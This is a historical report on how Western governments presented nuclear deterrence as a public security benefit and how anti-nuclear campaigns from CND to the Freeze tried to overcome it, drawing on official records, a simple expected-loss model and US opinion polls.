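# Nuclear deterrence as a public benefit: what anti-nuclear campaigners had to overcome, and how AI compares

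## What deterrence promised and what campaigners asked people to give up

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation that would do the attacker more harm than the attack could do it good. Western governments gave deterrence as their main reason for building and keeping nuclear arsenals during the Cold War. From the late 1950s onwards, large popular movements campaigned against those arsenals and won much less than they asked for. People who now want to slow or limit artificial intelligence (AI) often look to these movements for a precedent. A common reply is that anti-nuclear campaigners had an easier task, because nuclear weapons gave ordinary people nothing and so nobody had much to lose by giving them up, whereas AI gives people a great deal.

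Published versions of this reply are more careful. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts a weapon that no company sold for profit with a technology that is useful for coding, drug discovery and robotics. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes much the same contrast. Neither claims that nuclear weapons were worth nothing to the public. But it is easy to infer from "nobody bought one" that "nobody gained from one", which overlooks the fact that Western governments told their publics for forty years that the weapons kept them safe from invasion and blackmail, and that anyone who believed this had something to lose from disarmament.

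### Why NATO wanted nuclear weapons

The case for nuclear weapons began with the size of the Soviet army, which had stayed very large after the Second World War. Most Western planners thought that NATO, the alliance founded by the United States, Canada and ten European states in 1949, was greatly inferior in conventional (non-nuclear) forces, as Pedlow recounts in *NATO Strategy Documents 1949-1969*. Their plan of April 1950 called for 90 divisions and 8,004 combat aircraft by 1954, even with atomic bombing. But the alliance had also told its members that economic recovery was part of their security, and that they should defend themselves with as little manpower and money as possible. The atomic bomb, in which the Americans had a commanding lead, seemed to offer a way around this problem.

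In December 1949 the Danish defence minister raised his government's concerns about an explicit mention of the atomic bomb in NATO's strategy, and the ministers removed the words on the understanding that this changed nothing. NATO's planners were more explicit in *M.C. 48* (1954), writing that the Soviets must believe they could not overrun Europe quickly and that aggression would bring an immediate and devastating atomic counter-attack.

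Governments promised that this kind of deterrence would stop a nuclear war from starting, not that people would survive one, and they admitted that they could offer little protection if it failed. According to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, the British Minister of Defence, Duncan Sandys, told MPs when he presented his new defence policy in April 1957 that nobody could effectively defend Britain against an attack with hydrogen bombs. He said the country should therefore put its resources into preventing such a war rather than preparing to fight one, and that the "free world" had no protection against Communist aggression except the power to threaten nuclear retaliation.

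Most of the deterrent threat was American. Under extended deterrence, or the nuclear umbrella, a nuclear state promises to protect its allies with its own weapons. This gave West Germans, Danes and Dutch people a stake in arsenals their countries did not own. Sandys conceded that the West depended almost entirely on American nuclear strength, but he doubted that it always could, because a later administration might see Europe's defence differently once the Americans had rockets with a range of 5,000 miles. This was part of his case for a British hydrogen bomb. British voters thus had two layers of protection to consider, and Michael Heseltine (1983), then Defence Secretary, accused the Labour Party of wanting to remove both the British deterrent and the American bases, which he described as part of "America's nuclear shield over Europe".

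People feared nuclear blackmail as well as invasion. Nuclear blackmail means forcing concessions from a state by threatening it with nuclear weapons, so a country could lose the power to decide its own affairs without being invaded. This made the security argument harder to answer, because a campaigner who had persuaded an audience that the Soviet army would not invade still had to address the possibility that Moscow would issue demands.

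### Private gains and a public good

A private benefit is a gain that a person notices in daily life, such as a useful product, a job or lower taxes. Nuclear weapons brought few such benefits. *The H-bomber will always get through*, a post on the history blog Airminded, notes that the 1957 policy document that committed Britain to nuclear deterrence also ended National Service, the conscription of young men. Britain then had about 700,000 men under arms, somewhat fewer than half of them conscripts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Behind Britain’s New Defense Policy*. The following year ministers confirmed that they planned to end conscription by December 1962 (Hansard, 1958). There were also some tax concessions, but the main saving was in manpower, and the government warned people not to expect many more concessions because the new weapons were expensive.

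The end of National Service was a concrete gain for a British boy of fourteen in 1957, but it is less clear how much of it he owed to the bomb. Sandys took it for granted in the same debate that the Labour opposition also wanted to end National Service, and the United States, with a far larger arsenal, went on drafting men until 1973. The bomb probably made the decision easier for a government that already wanted to make it. At most, this was a private benefit to a single generation in Britain.

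Nuclear deterrence mainly offered a security benefit, meaning the protection from invasion, attack or blackmail that people believe a technology gives their country. This protection is a public good because it serves everyone at once and nobody can exclude anyone else from it. If the deterrent worked, it protected the people marching against it as much as it protected government ministers. Nobody had to buy it, sign up for it or approve of it, so nothing in daily life reminded people that they had it.

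Deterrence was also very hard to test. Someone who doubts that an AI model is useful can try it for an afternoon, but people in 1960 had no comparable way to check whether nuclear weapons were keeping the Soviet army out of Hamburg. The border would be quiet if deterrence was working, but also if the Soviet leaders had never meant to attack. Sandys himself supplied evidence for both explanations. He told the House that he had seen the Soviet Union's vast building programmes the previous summer and found it hard to see how the Russians could have any interest in war. A few sentences later he insisted that neither side dared lower its guard, because neither trusted the other.

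Neither governments nor campaigners could prove whether nuclear weapons protected anyone. Only an attack would have settled the question, and by then it would have been too late to change policy, so people had to decide whom to trust.

### Three waves of campaigning

David Meyer, who studies protest movements, describes campaigning against nuclear weapons as episodic, with peaks that follow changes in world politics, technology and strategy as well as the patient work of organisers.

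A first wave of campaigning began in 1957, driven by alarm at hydrogen bombs and their tests. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) began in Britain that November, after the writer J. B. Priestley had urged the country to give up its bomb. Its Easter marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston drew 60,000 people in 1959 and 150,000 in both 1961 and 1962. The wave subsided around 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground.

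The next wave of protest came in the early 1980s, as superpower relations worsened. The Soviet Union was deploying new SS-20 missiles that could reach Western Europe, and NATO planned to respond by placing American cruise and Pershing II missiles there. CND's membership peaked at 110,000 in 1983. In the United States, the Freeze, a campaign for a mutual US-Soviet halt to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, helped draw about a million people to a rally in New York in June 1982. Governing parties responded with arguments about security. In *Mr Major's Speech on Nuclear Disarmament* (1981), John Major, then a Conservative MP and later Prime Minister, told young party members that the highest aim of policy was peace and security, and that CND marches would never achieve it. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to scrap the missiles at the centre of the European protests.

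The most recent wave of campaigning took place more at conferences than in the streets. Campaigners and sympathetic governments based their case on what any nuclear explosion would do to people, whoever set it off. In July 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations for a treaty banning the weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

These movements asked for different sacrifices. CND wanted unilateral disarmament, meaning that Britain should give up its nuclear weapons whatever other states did. Nearly every Western government said it favoured multilateral disarmament, in which states reduce their nuclear weapons only by agreement with others that do the same. Sandys told the Commons that there would be no real safety in the world without disarmament. The Freeze asked for less than either kind of disarmament, since both superpowers would have kept the weapons they already had. The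 2017 treaty is harder to classify. It is an agreement among many states, but joining it would come close to a unilateral step for a country under the American umbrella, because that country would give up its nuclear protection while the nuclear powers kept their arsenals.

### How much a citizen had to believe

The model below illustrates the differences with simple arithmetic. It is this report's own, its numbers are made up, and it assumes a citizen much more methodical than most.

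The citizen fears two things over, say, the next ten years. One is nuclear war, which would bring a loss of size N. The other is invasion or successful blackmail, which would bring a smaller loss, C. Let p be the chance of nuclear war, as the citizen sees it, if the country keeps its weapons, and q the chance if it gives them up. Let s be the chance of invasion or blackmail with the weapons and r the chance without them. The expected loss from keeping the weapons is then p × N + s × C, and the expected loss from giving them up is q × N + r × C. Giving them up looks better when

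(p − q) × N > (r − s) × C

In words, the reduction in the danger of nuclear war, multiplied by how bad that war would be, must exceed the added danger of invasion or blackmail, multiplied by how bad that would be. If nuclear weapons gave people nothing, then r equals s, the right-hand side is zero, and a campaigner need only show that the weapons make nuclear war a little more likely.

Suppose instead that the citizen thinks nuclear war is twenty times as bad as Soviet domination (N = 20C), puts the chance of nuclear war at 2% with the weapons and 1% without them, and puts the chance of invasion or blackmail at 1% while the country keeps them. The left-hand side is then 0.01 × 20C, or 0.20C, so giving up the weapons is better only if r is below 21%. This citizen agrees with the campaigners that nuclear war is by far the worse evil and that disarmament would halve the risk of it, but a minister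 could still win the argument by persuading the citizen that a disarmed Britain would face a 25% chance of Soviet blackmail.

A campaigner can try to change any of the terms. The table changes one term at a time and keeps the rest of the example the same.

| What the campaigner persuades the citizen of | Change | Giving up wins while r is below |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | none | 21% |
| The weapons are more dangerous than they look | p from 2% to 3% | 41% |
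| Disarmament removes more of the danger | q from 1% to 0.5% | 31% |
| Nuclear war would be worse than people think | N doubled | 41% |
| Foreign domination would be less terrible | C halved | 41% |
| The weapons do not stop blackmail anyway | s from 1% to 5% | 25% |
| A disarmed country could protect itself by other means | r itself falls | 21% |

Governments could argue that each of these numbers should be higher or lower in their favor, and much of the public debate consisted of the two sides disputing them in this way. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, offered the "crude generalization" that opponents of the weapons feared nuclear war more than they feared the Soviets, while supporters feared the Soviets more. Each side emphasized the danger it feared more and tried to reassure people about the other.

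McMahan, a philosopher, also made an argument similar to this model. He argued, roughly, that nuclear war would be a far greater evil than Soviet domination, and that an American move to non-nuclear defence would reduce the chance of war without raising the chance of domination by a significantly greater amount, so giving up the weapons would be better than the existing policy. The argument depends mostly on N. McMahan counted the interests of people in neutral countries and of future generations, who might never exist after a nuclear war. If that raises N to 99C, disarmament is the better choice in the example at any r below 100%.

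But McMahan conceded that the chance of Soviet domination was low under deterrence, so disarmament could raise it a lot. If the chance of nuclear war was also low, disarmament could reduce it only a little. In the example, even disarmament that eliminated the chance of nuclear war (q = 0) would be better than deterrence only if r stayed below 41%. A movement for unilateral disarmament therefore needed its audience to think nuclear war fairly likely, which may partly explain why support came in waves.

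The model simplifies in ways that could favour either side. The citizen in it can assume that q is smaller than p, but defenders of deterrence could deny this. Perhaps only the threat of retaliation was preventing a nuclear attack, in which case giving up the weapons raises both dangers and is never the better choice. The model also treats nuclear war as equally bad whether or not the country is armed. In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey (1985) restated an argument from three years earlier that a two-sided nuclear war would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. By expected deaths alone, deterrence is then better only if it makes nuclear war more than fifteen times less likely. With p at 2%, the chance of an attack on the disarmed country could rise to 30% before the expected deaths were equal. That comparison leaves out blackmail, which Lackey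 discussed elsewhere and which was a large part of what people feared.

Nobody could measure any of these probabilities. In *Moral paradoxes of nuclear deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka, one of Lackey's critics, accepted that in some situations with enormous stakes, reliable expected utilities (the average value of possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) cannot be calculated. The model can be used to see which beliefs a campaign had to change, but not to judge whether disarmament would have been wise.

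It does show why campaigners had reason to prefer mutual agreements. If both sides give up the same weapons, and each can check on the other, neither can use them for blackmail, and r falls back towards s. With r at 2%, the citizen in the example compares a gain of 0.20C with a loss of 0.01C, and the choice is easy. A mutual halt disturbs the balance even less, but it removes less of the danger. If it cut the chance of nuclear war only from 2% to 1.8%, the gain would be 0.04C, and the halt would be worthwhile only if r was below 5%.

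However, an agreement on nuclear weapons would not remove the Soviet army. Sandys argued in 1957 that nuclear disarmament by itself would be disastrous even if every country took part, because Russia would always be able to keep larger conventional forces. On this view, r stays above s even if both sides keep their word. Some MPs called out "No" in response. In April 1981, as the second wave was growing, the Defence Secretary John Nott told the Commons that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had a substantial numerical advantage in Europe in both nuclear and conventional forces (Hansard 1981). Anyone who accepted that count could also object to a mutual halt, because it would leave the Soviet lead in place.

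## Official records: what governments told and offered the public

Governments had an advantage over campaigners in winning public trust because they held the secret figures and decided which to release. They also recorded their own discussions, which historians can now compare with their speeches. The American records from 1953 are especially useful because the government planned that year to tell the public how serious the nuclear danger was, but could not find a way to do so.

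### Project Candor

In January 1953 a panel of consultants under Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the wartime bomb laboratory, sent the State Department a report on the arms race. The panel had realised that the Soviet Union would one day have enough bombs to destroy American civilisation, however many more the Americans had. *Candor And Korea*, a chapter on Eisenhower's early speeches that draws on internal government papers, says this stunned the panel's members. They could not say when that day would come. *Eisenhower’s Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a set of lecture notes, says they thought the Soviets might need anywhere from 600 to 15,000 atomic bombs to wreck the American economy beyond recovery. American air defences at the time would probably have stopped at most one attacker in five.

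The panel worried that the public was complacent and urged the government to make people much more aware of the danger. It also wanted officials to be free to change policy quickly, and to release whatever information would win support for the changes and for higher taxes.

Eisenhower had come to a similar view before he took office. According to *The Cabinet* (1953), a press report in the CIA's files, he believed that Americans often opposed necessary programmes because they did not fully understand the reasons for them. He thought people would never have allowed the army to demobilise so hastily if they had known how strong the Soviet Union was in 1945.

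In May 1953 a committee of the National Security Council, where the president and his chief advisers settle foreign and defence policy, recommended "an affirmative policy of candor toward the American people". According to *Candor And Korea*, the committee wanted the public to support whatever the government had to do, without reacting in extreme ways. Too little fear could lead to too little military spending and too much fear to too much, and either could weaken people's enthusiasm for a cold war with no end in sight. The committee also wanted government information programmes to teach that atomic weapons differed from other weapons only in degree, because the government would be freer to use them if the public accepted this. Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, had agreed in March that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on using the bomb.

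C. D. Jackson, a magazine publisher who had become Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare, was responsible for carrying it out. He wanted the public to adjust to "an enduring condition of national emergency". Sherman Adams, the president's chief of staff, called the project "fiber-toughening for the long pull".

Americans heard an early version of the message on 19 May, when Eisenhower gave a national broadcast on the cost of security. He said they lived in "an age of peril" and would have to stay armed indefinitely. He asked them to support military spending that would delay the tax cuts he had promised. In return he offered "permanent security", meaning a lasting ability to hold off a threat that would also last. *Candor And Korea* argues that the word "security" suited his purpose because it both raised and eased fear.

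The planners intended something much larger. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Operation Candor Plan to Educate Americans About the Soviet Threat* summarises a memorandum of 22 July on the theme of the "Age of Peril". *The Cabinet* lists seven radio and television speeches, to begin in October.

| Speakers | Subject |
|---|---|
| Eisenhower | The state of the world, with secret information about American and Soviet atomic strength |
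| Secretary of State Dulles and Senator Alexander Wiley | Foreign policy, and the need for allies and foreign bases |
| Defense Secretary Charles Wilson, his deputy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Air defence, and the danger of relaxing military preparations |
| Allen Dulles of the CIA and Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission | Soviet atomic strength, perhaps with an estimate of the stockpile, if Eisenhower agreed |
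| Treasury Secretary George Humphrey | Taxes, the balanced budget and who would pay for air defence |
| Henry Cabot Lodge and Harold Stassen | Collective security and the United Nations |
| Eisenhower | Summing up |

None of the seven went on air. Humphrey had warned in May against telling people grim facts before the government could say what it would do to defend them, and the drafts had this problem. Eisenhower complained that they told people too much or too little and were uniformly dull. *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor* quotes a description of them as Soviet attack followed by American counterattack, with "no hope, no way out at the end". Jackson also found them too grim. On 21 September, Stewart Alsop wrote in the *Washington Post* about Eisenhower's continuing efforts to get the campaign going, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's summary of the article.

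The speechwriters struggled because a frank speech had to explain what would happen if deterrence failed, and the government had little reassurance to offer about that. Officials who wanted the public to value nuclear protection could not describe it fully without frightening people. This suggests that the security benefit was easier to promote in general terms than in detail, and campaigners who dwelt on the details of nuclear war were using material that the White House had decided was too grim to broadcast.

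### Atoms for Peace

The problem became more urgent in August 1953, when the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, announced that his country had the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Within days, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's summary of his memorandum, an American official named Charles Norberg suggested that Candor answer the claim by comparing the two countries' science and technology more broadly. The Soviets then tested a weapon about twenty times as powerful as their first bomb of 1949.

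That same month Eisenhower sent Strauss a memorandum with a new idea. The United States and the Soviet Union would both give fissionable material, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb, to an international pool for peaceful use. Jackson confirmed in a 1955 letter to a journalist that the idea was Eisenhower's own. The letter is the subject of the Eisenhower Foundation's *C. D. Jackson Explains the Origins and Development*.

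*Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* explains the idea's military attractions. The Americans had far more fissionable material than the Soviets, so they could give some away and keep their lead. The Soviets would have to give up so much that they might never collect enough for a knockout blow. The scheme needed no intrusive inspections in either country, and if Moscow refused to join, Moscow would look bad in the poorer countries that stood to benefit. Eisenhower called the scheme "Baruch by the backdoor", after the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviets had rejected. Strauss worked out a way of diluting the material so heavily that a thief would need a supertanker of it to make one bomb, but he warned that the pool would not delay the danger by much, because hydrogen bombs required much less fissionable material.

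Eisenhower presented the plan to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The first part of his speech covered much of what Candor was meant to tell Americans. He described the size of the American arsenal, acknowledged that the Soviets now knew how to make atomic weapons too, and said that even a vast superiority in weapons could not by itself prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack. He then made a hopeful proposal, which the summer's drafts had lacked. A new international agency would put atomic energy to peaceful use, and one of its special purposes would be to bring abundant electricity to parts of the world that were short of power. At the end of *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) pledged that the United States would "help solve the fearful atomic dilemma". Officials soon drafted a strategy to promote the proposal at home and abroad, which the Eisenhower Foundation's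 *Operations Coordinating Board Develops a Strategy to Promote Eisenhower’s Atoms for Peace* dates to February 1954.

Historians and archivists disagree about how much of this was sincere. The Eisenhower Library says that Eisenhower felt a moral duty to warn the world and wanted to turn the atom from a scourge into a benefit. *Candor And Korea* points out that the campaign behind the speech had nothing to do with disarmament, and that the administration had decided that spring not to make any serious proposals for it. According to the lecture notes, Eisenhower also doubted that nuclear power would ever be economical and thought it was probably at least ten years away. In 1956 Dulles told Congress that the programme's main attraction was that it would help stop the Soviets from acquiring enough material for a devastating attack. Congress wanted to hear that, so his statement does not prove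 that the peaceful purpose was a pretence. But electricity clearly mattered less to the government than the speech implied.

The Atoms for Peace speech was also the closest Eisenhower came to offering people a private benefit from nuclear technology, and that benefit came from reactors. Reactors and weapons were harder to separate in practice than in principle. Soviet officials objected in March 1954 that power reactors would produce plutonium, which states could use in weapons, and according to the lecture notes, sharing technology under the programme helped India, Pakistan, Israel and several other countries with their weapons efforts. But a campaigner could still accept everything the speech promised to the power-starved without conceding that anyone needed a nuclear arsenal.

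### How British governments answered CND

Eisenhower's planners had worried about public apathy, but four years later the British government faced public alarm. Harold Macmillan, who became Prime Minister in January 1957, brought in Charles Hill to co-ordinate government information. Cohen (2019), in *Hearts and minds*, a doctoral thesis on the propaganda battle over the British deterrent between 1957 and 1963, argues that Hill's role was partly a response to rising anxiety about the arms race. Hill and Macmillan's chief press officer, Harold Evans, had full access to the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. They simplified the government's message on defence, and Hill put more resources into briefing the journalists who covered Parliament. The mass-circulation newspapers mostly supported the deterrent already.

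Cohen finds that outdated broadcasting rules and hostility to the anti-nuclear message limited CND's chance to use television to get around the newspapers. Some broadcasters wanted to question nuclear policy, but this conflicted with the BBC's traditional principles of balance and impartiality. The government prevented Lord Hailsham, who was on its own side, from staging a parliamentary debate on nuclear fallout, and it stopped CND from obtaining civil defence materials that were publicly available. Meanwhile, it paid a private company to make films reassuring people that they could prepare for a nuclear attack.

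Some of these efforts failed. According to Cohen, CND discredited the official case for civil defence and helped push both the government and public opinion towards ending atmospheric nuclear tests. In 1962 Macmillan agreed to meet a group of women from CND and tried to persuade them that Britain needed the deterrent, which suggests that he could no longer ignore them. But CND could not undermine public confidence in a strong defence, which the government had successfully identified with the deterrent.

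It is hard to say how much the restrictions mattered. If people seldom heard anyone challenge the deterrent on television, that may partly explain their support for it. But CND faced the same restrictions when it attacked civil defence, and it won that argument, possibly because anyone who knew what a hydrogen bomb did could see that a householder had little protection against it, whereas nobody could check whether the deterrent was holding back the Soviet Union. Cohen also blames CND for never settling an internal debate about how to get media attention.

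In the 1980s Margaret Thatcher's government had less success in sidelining its critics. It first tried to ignore or marginalise the peace groups, but they had found significant support across the country, according to an online collection of archive material from LSE and the Open University. Ministers then had to explain at length why Britain should accept American cruise missiles and buy Trident, an American submarine-launched missile, to replace its ageing Polaris force.

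The Earl of Avon summarised the government's case in the House of Lords in July 1982 (Hansard, 1982). He said that the government shared the public's abhorrence of nuclear weapons, but that Russia would certainly not follow if Britain disarmed alone. Unilateral disarmament would therefore put Britain and its NATO partners at serious risk, he argued, and the best hope of reducing the weapons was to negotiate limits on both sides' forces. This was a careful answer to CND, because it let people support the government while still hating the bomb.

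Members of the Conservative Party also set up organisations that were much less polite. One, Youth for Multilateral Disarmament, used its name to claim disarmament as its own cause. One of its posters showed Stalin holding a mask, to suggest that the peace movement was a Soviet front. After the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, the group warned in another poster that a country willing to attack an unarmed plane would also bomb an unarmed Britain. The Coalition for Peace through Security claimed in a leaflet that CND stood for "Communists, Neutralists, Defeatists" and compared CND's members to the appeasers of the 1930s. One of the Coalition's posters showed the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev joking with Hitler that the British never learn.

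Voters considering unilateral disarmament mainly had to judge how much more danger a disarmed country would face. The airliner and appeasement posters addressed this question with examples that people already knew, and the 1930s were a powerful one in a country where anyone over fifty could remember the war. Neither example was good evidence about nuclear weapons, since LSE describes the shooting down of the airliner as accidental and Hitler's Germany had never faced a nuclear threat. The attacks on CND as a Communist front were instead meant to weaken voters' trust in its judgement of the Soviet Union, because a campaigner who seemed to be working for Moscow could not credibly reassure them about it.

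### The case against the Freeze

American opponents of the Freeze had a harder task, because they could not simply say that a mutual halt would leave the country defenceless. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington that supported Ronald Reagan's defence policy, made a fuller argument in *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*. It was published on 3 November 1982, the day after voters in several states backed the Freeze.

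In its paper, Heritage disputed six assumptions that it believed lay behind the Freeze. The first was that deterrence is immoral. Several American church leaders had condemned even the threat to use nuclear weapons, and Heritage replied that the most important question was which policy would prevent war. It called deterrence the principal reason the superpowers had not fought each other since 1945, and contrasted those years with the first four decades of the century, which included two world wars. It argued that if the United States renounced nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would take more risks and war would become more likely. Heritage acknowledged that many supporters of the Freeze did not want total disarmament, but argued that the church leaders' moral position led there.

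The other five assumptions concerned the military balance and the Freeze itself. Heritage denied that the two sides were in an arms race. By its count, the Soviet Union had deployed at least nineteen new or significantly upgraded strategic missiles since 1971, and the United States only three. It also denied that both sides had far more weapons than they could need. It rejected the claim that their forces were roughly equal, since it believed the Soviets were ahead. It argued that a freeze would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to verify. A freeze would also make later reductions less likely, because the Soviets would have no reason to trade away a lead that the agreement had made permanent.

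Reagan made several of these points himself. In March 1983, two weeks before he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles in flight, he told a convention of evangelical Christians that a freeze would be "a very dangerous fraud". He said it would reward the Soviet Union for its military build-up and be virtually impossible to verify.

The argument about verification was the strongest of these, since a mutual halt protects both sides only if each can see that the other has stopped. The missile count was weaker evidence than it looked, because it was a count of types, and a country can deploy few new types and still have plenty of missiles and warheads. Heritage's claims were also in some tension with each other, since if deterrence had kept the peace while the Soviets built up their lead, it is not obvious why it would fail once both sides stopped building. Heritage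 could answer that the lead would matter in a crisis even if it did not cause a war. But this is a fear of pressure and blackmail more than of attack, and the history of the two world wars does little to support it.

People could dislike nuclear weapons and still accept the British or American case for deterrence. Avon said he abhorred the weapons, and Heritage assumed that most opponents of the Freeze also hoped for the day when production would end. Both asked people to believe that the Soviet Union could not be trusted to stop when the West did.

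### Savings, conscription and jobs

Eisenhower, like NATO's planners, was attracted by the saving on large armies. In October 1953 the National Security Council gave him a paper, NSC 162/2, that became the basis of his "New Look" defence policy, which relied on nuclear weapons so that the United States could spend less on conventional forces. Its opening, which Alpha History reproduces, sets out the problems of meeting the Soviet threat and of doing so without seriously weakening the American economy or undermining the country's values. Cost had been on the agenda from early in the administration. On 31 March, the Treasury Secretary and the Director of the Budget Bureau attended with the Secretary of Defense when the National Security Council (1953) met civilian consultants to discuss security programmes "in relation to their costs".

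But people do not necessarily notice when their government saves money. While Eisenhower's advisers were designing a cheaper defence, he was telling them that they would need a vigorous campaign to educate the public if they wanted more tax money. Humphrey's Candor broadcast would have been about who was going to pay. In 1953, taxpayers heard that their tax cuts would be late. The New Look may have spared them the cost of a much larger army, but they would have had to imagine that army to feel any better off.

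The end of National Service, which came with the cuts to conventional forces in Britain's 1957 Defence White Paper, was a more visible gain, but people could stop noticing it. By 1983 the first men to escape the call-up were in their forties, and a student deciding whether to join a CND march had never expected to be conscripted.

Cohen describes how Macmillan also used the bomb to reassert Britain's standing in the world after the Suez crisis of 1956, when American pressure had forced Britain to abandon an invasion of Egypt. National standing is a public benefit distinct from protection against attack. Some voters probably cared about it, and they would have lost it through unilateral disarmament even if the Soviet Union had posed no threat.

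By the 1980s the campaigners were the ones offering savings. The Freeze proposal on Michigan's 1982 ballot urged Congress to move money from cancelled weapons programmes to civilian use. New Jersey's proposal asked the government to use the savings for "human needs and tax reduction". At least in the domestic budget, American voters had more to gain than to lose from the Freeze.

Unlike most voters, workers at warhead plants, nuclear bases and submarine yards could have lost their jobs through disarmament. Yet jobs were not a prominent part of the national case for the weapons. No Candor speech was about employment, and neither were any of the six assumptions that Heritage disputed. When Avon defended Trident in the Lords, he called it the most cost-effective way of keeping a deterrent, which is an argument for spending as little as possible. This is weak evidence about the places where the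 jobs were. A politician defending a shipyard would have talked to its workers about jobs, and they may have cared about little else. But their stake was in having work, and an order for conventional submarines could have protected a shipyard job just as well.

### Claims about public opinion

These records are good evidence of what governments said and what they hoped to achieve by it, but much poorer evidence of what people believed. The planners of Candor assumed that Americans were apathetic about the atomic danger. Heritage interpreted the votes for the Freeze as expressing general hopes for a safer world. Both had a policy to defend and were guessing at other people's reasons.

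The Lords argued about this question in July 1982, when Lord Jenkins of Putney asked whether the government would act on a poll in which 63% of people disapproved of buying Trident. Avon replied that the wording of the question was crucial, and that most people would support the deterrent if they had all the relevant facts. Another peer called such polls worthless because the public lacked the information to reach a balanced judgement, though governments had kept much of that information secret. Duncan Sandys, who had presented the 1957 policy, suggested that opinion polls were not the way to decide defence policy, and Avon agreed. When Jenkins complained that the government believed what it wanted to believe, Avon replied that of course it did, and that Jenkins did too.

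## Opinion polls in the United States

Pollsters began asking Americans about the atomic bomb soon after Hiroshima was bombed in August 1945, so we can check officials' assumptions about public opinion against a long record. But most of the questions were about war, worry or policy, and pollsters seem to have rarely asked people directly what they thought the weapons did for them. We mostly have to infer how far Americans believed in nuclear protection during the Cold War from their answers to other questions. A series of surveys that began in 1993 included more direct questions about the benefits, but the Soviet Union no longer existed by then.

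### The surveys of 1946

The American Social Science Research Council had a committee that planned two rounds of interviews for June and August 1946, before and after the navy tested atomic bombs at Bikini. Eberhart (1947) reported the results. By August, 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb. A large group thought it had made peace easier to keep, since fear of it would stop other countries from attacking the United States. Many people also reasoned that no government would start a war in which any side might use so terrible a weapon. Ordinary Americans were thus making arguments for deterrence three years before NATO was founded.

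These beliefs did not fit well with what the same people expected next. Only 2% said other countries could never make the bomb, and only 5% that it would take them ten years or "a long time". Many of those who thought the American monopoly was keeping the peace also thought it would soon end, and they did not connect the two. Well over a third expected the United States to find a defence before anyone else had the bomb, mainly because they had great faith in American science.

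Interviewers also asked whether the United Nations should control the bomb. People overwhelmingly opposed this as a foolish risk to American security. Eberhart warns that most of them took it to mean giving the secret to foreign countries, and a third of the public could not say what the United Nations was for. Even so, supporters of international control were already asking people to give up something they valued.

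Interviewers also asked "How worried do you think people in this country are about the atomic bomb?" and then asked people about their own worry. Half said they were not worried at all, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Only one in seven of the unworried said there was no real threat, for instance because only Americans had the bomb or because there would be a defence, so faith in the bomb does not seem to explain most of this calm. Most of the others accepted that the bomb was dangerous but gave reasons for not worrying that could apply to any distant problem. An apple picker earning a dollar a bushel saw no need to think about it. Another person knew that the bomb could wipe out cities, "but I let the government worry about it".

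That answer is hard to classify because the speaker trusted the officials who would soon claim that the bomb prevented war, but was not making that claim. A campaigner might have found this trust as hard to weaken as a considered belief in deterrence.

### Beliefs that lasted and one that did not

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than fifty studies of American attitudes to nuclear war, drawing heavily on Kramer, Kalick and Milburn's earlier review of the polls from 1945 to 1982. She found that people's beliefs had changed very little in forty years. Since 1946, for example, between 63% and 79% had thought that any new major war would be nuclear.

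The main exception was whether people expected to survive a nuclear war. About 40% rated their chances as poor in the 1950s, and about 70% did by 1983. In the early 1950s, 68% thought the American military would either protect the country completely from an atomic attack or at least prevent heavy damage, but by the 1980s people no longer believed this.

The protection that Americans could believe in had therefore narrowed. In the early 1950s many of them seem to have believed that the armed forces could still protect them once a war had started. Thirty years later they could only hope that nuclear weapons would prevent a war, which was all that Duncan Sandys had offered the British in 1957.

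The largest study of the polls, political scientist Thomas Graham's *The Politics of Failure* (1989), compared more than 500 surveys from 1938 to 1988 with government decisions on four attempts at arms control. It found that Americans were well aware of nuclear issues but knew very little about the details. Between 25% and 40%, depending on the issue, paid any attention to nuclear and foreign policy. Americans' awareness, knowledge and interest were about twice as high for the weapons as for arms control talks or agreements. This put campaigners at a disadvantage, because people were much more familiar with the weapons that were supposed to protect them than with the proposed alternative.

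Graham also found that opinion was fairly stable. Most people formed their views from events in the news, not from experts and officials, and pressure from policy-makers had relatively little effect on them. If this is right, speeches like those planned for Project Candor could not by themselves have created the public's belief in nuclear protection, and the Soviet Union's conduct probably did more to create it.

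### Why concern faded after 1963

*From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, and that the figure had fallen to 16% by 1965. When Gallup asked people in 1969 for the two or three most important problems facing the nation, 63% mentioned Vietnam and only 2% mentioned the danger of nuclear war. Yet the arms race had not slowed. The United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the 1963 test ban treaty than in the five years before it, though it now tested underground.

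Boyer, a historian, gives several reasons for the loss of interest. Treaties gave an appearance of progress, and once tests moved underground there was less to see or report. Publicity for peaceful uses of atomic energy, which had begun with Eisenhower's speech in 1953, competed with darker images of the atom. Protesters then turned their energy to the Vietnam War. Boyer also attributes part of the loss of interest to deterrence theory, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained to the public in 1967. The theory implied that a bigger arsenal did not have to mean a bigger danger.

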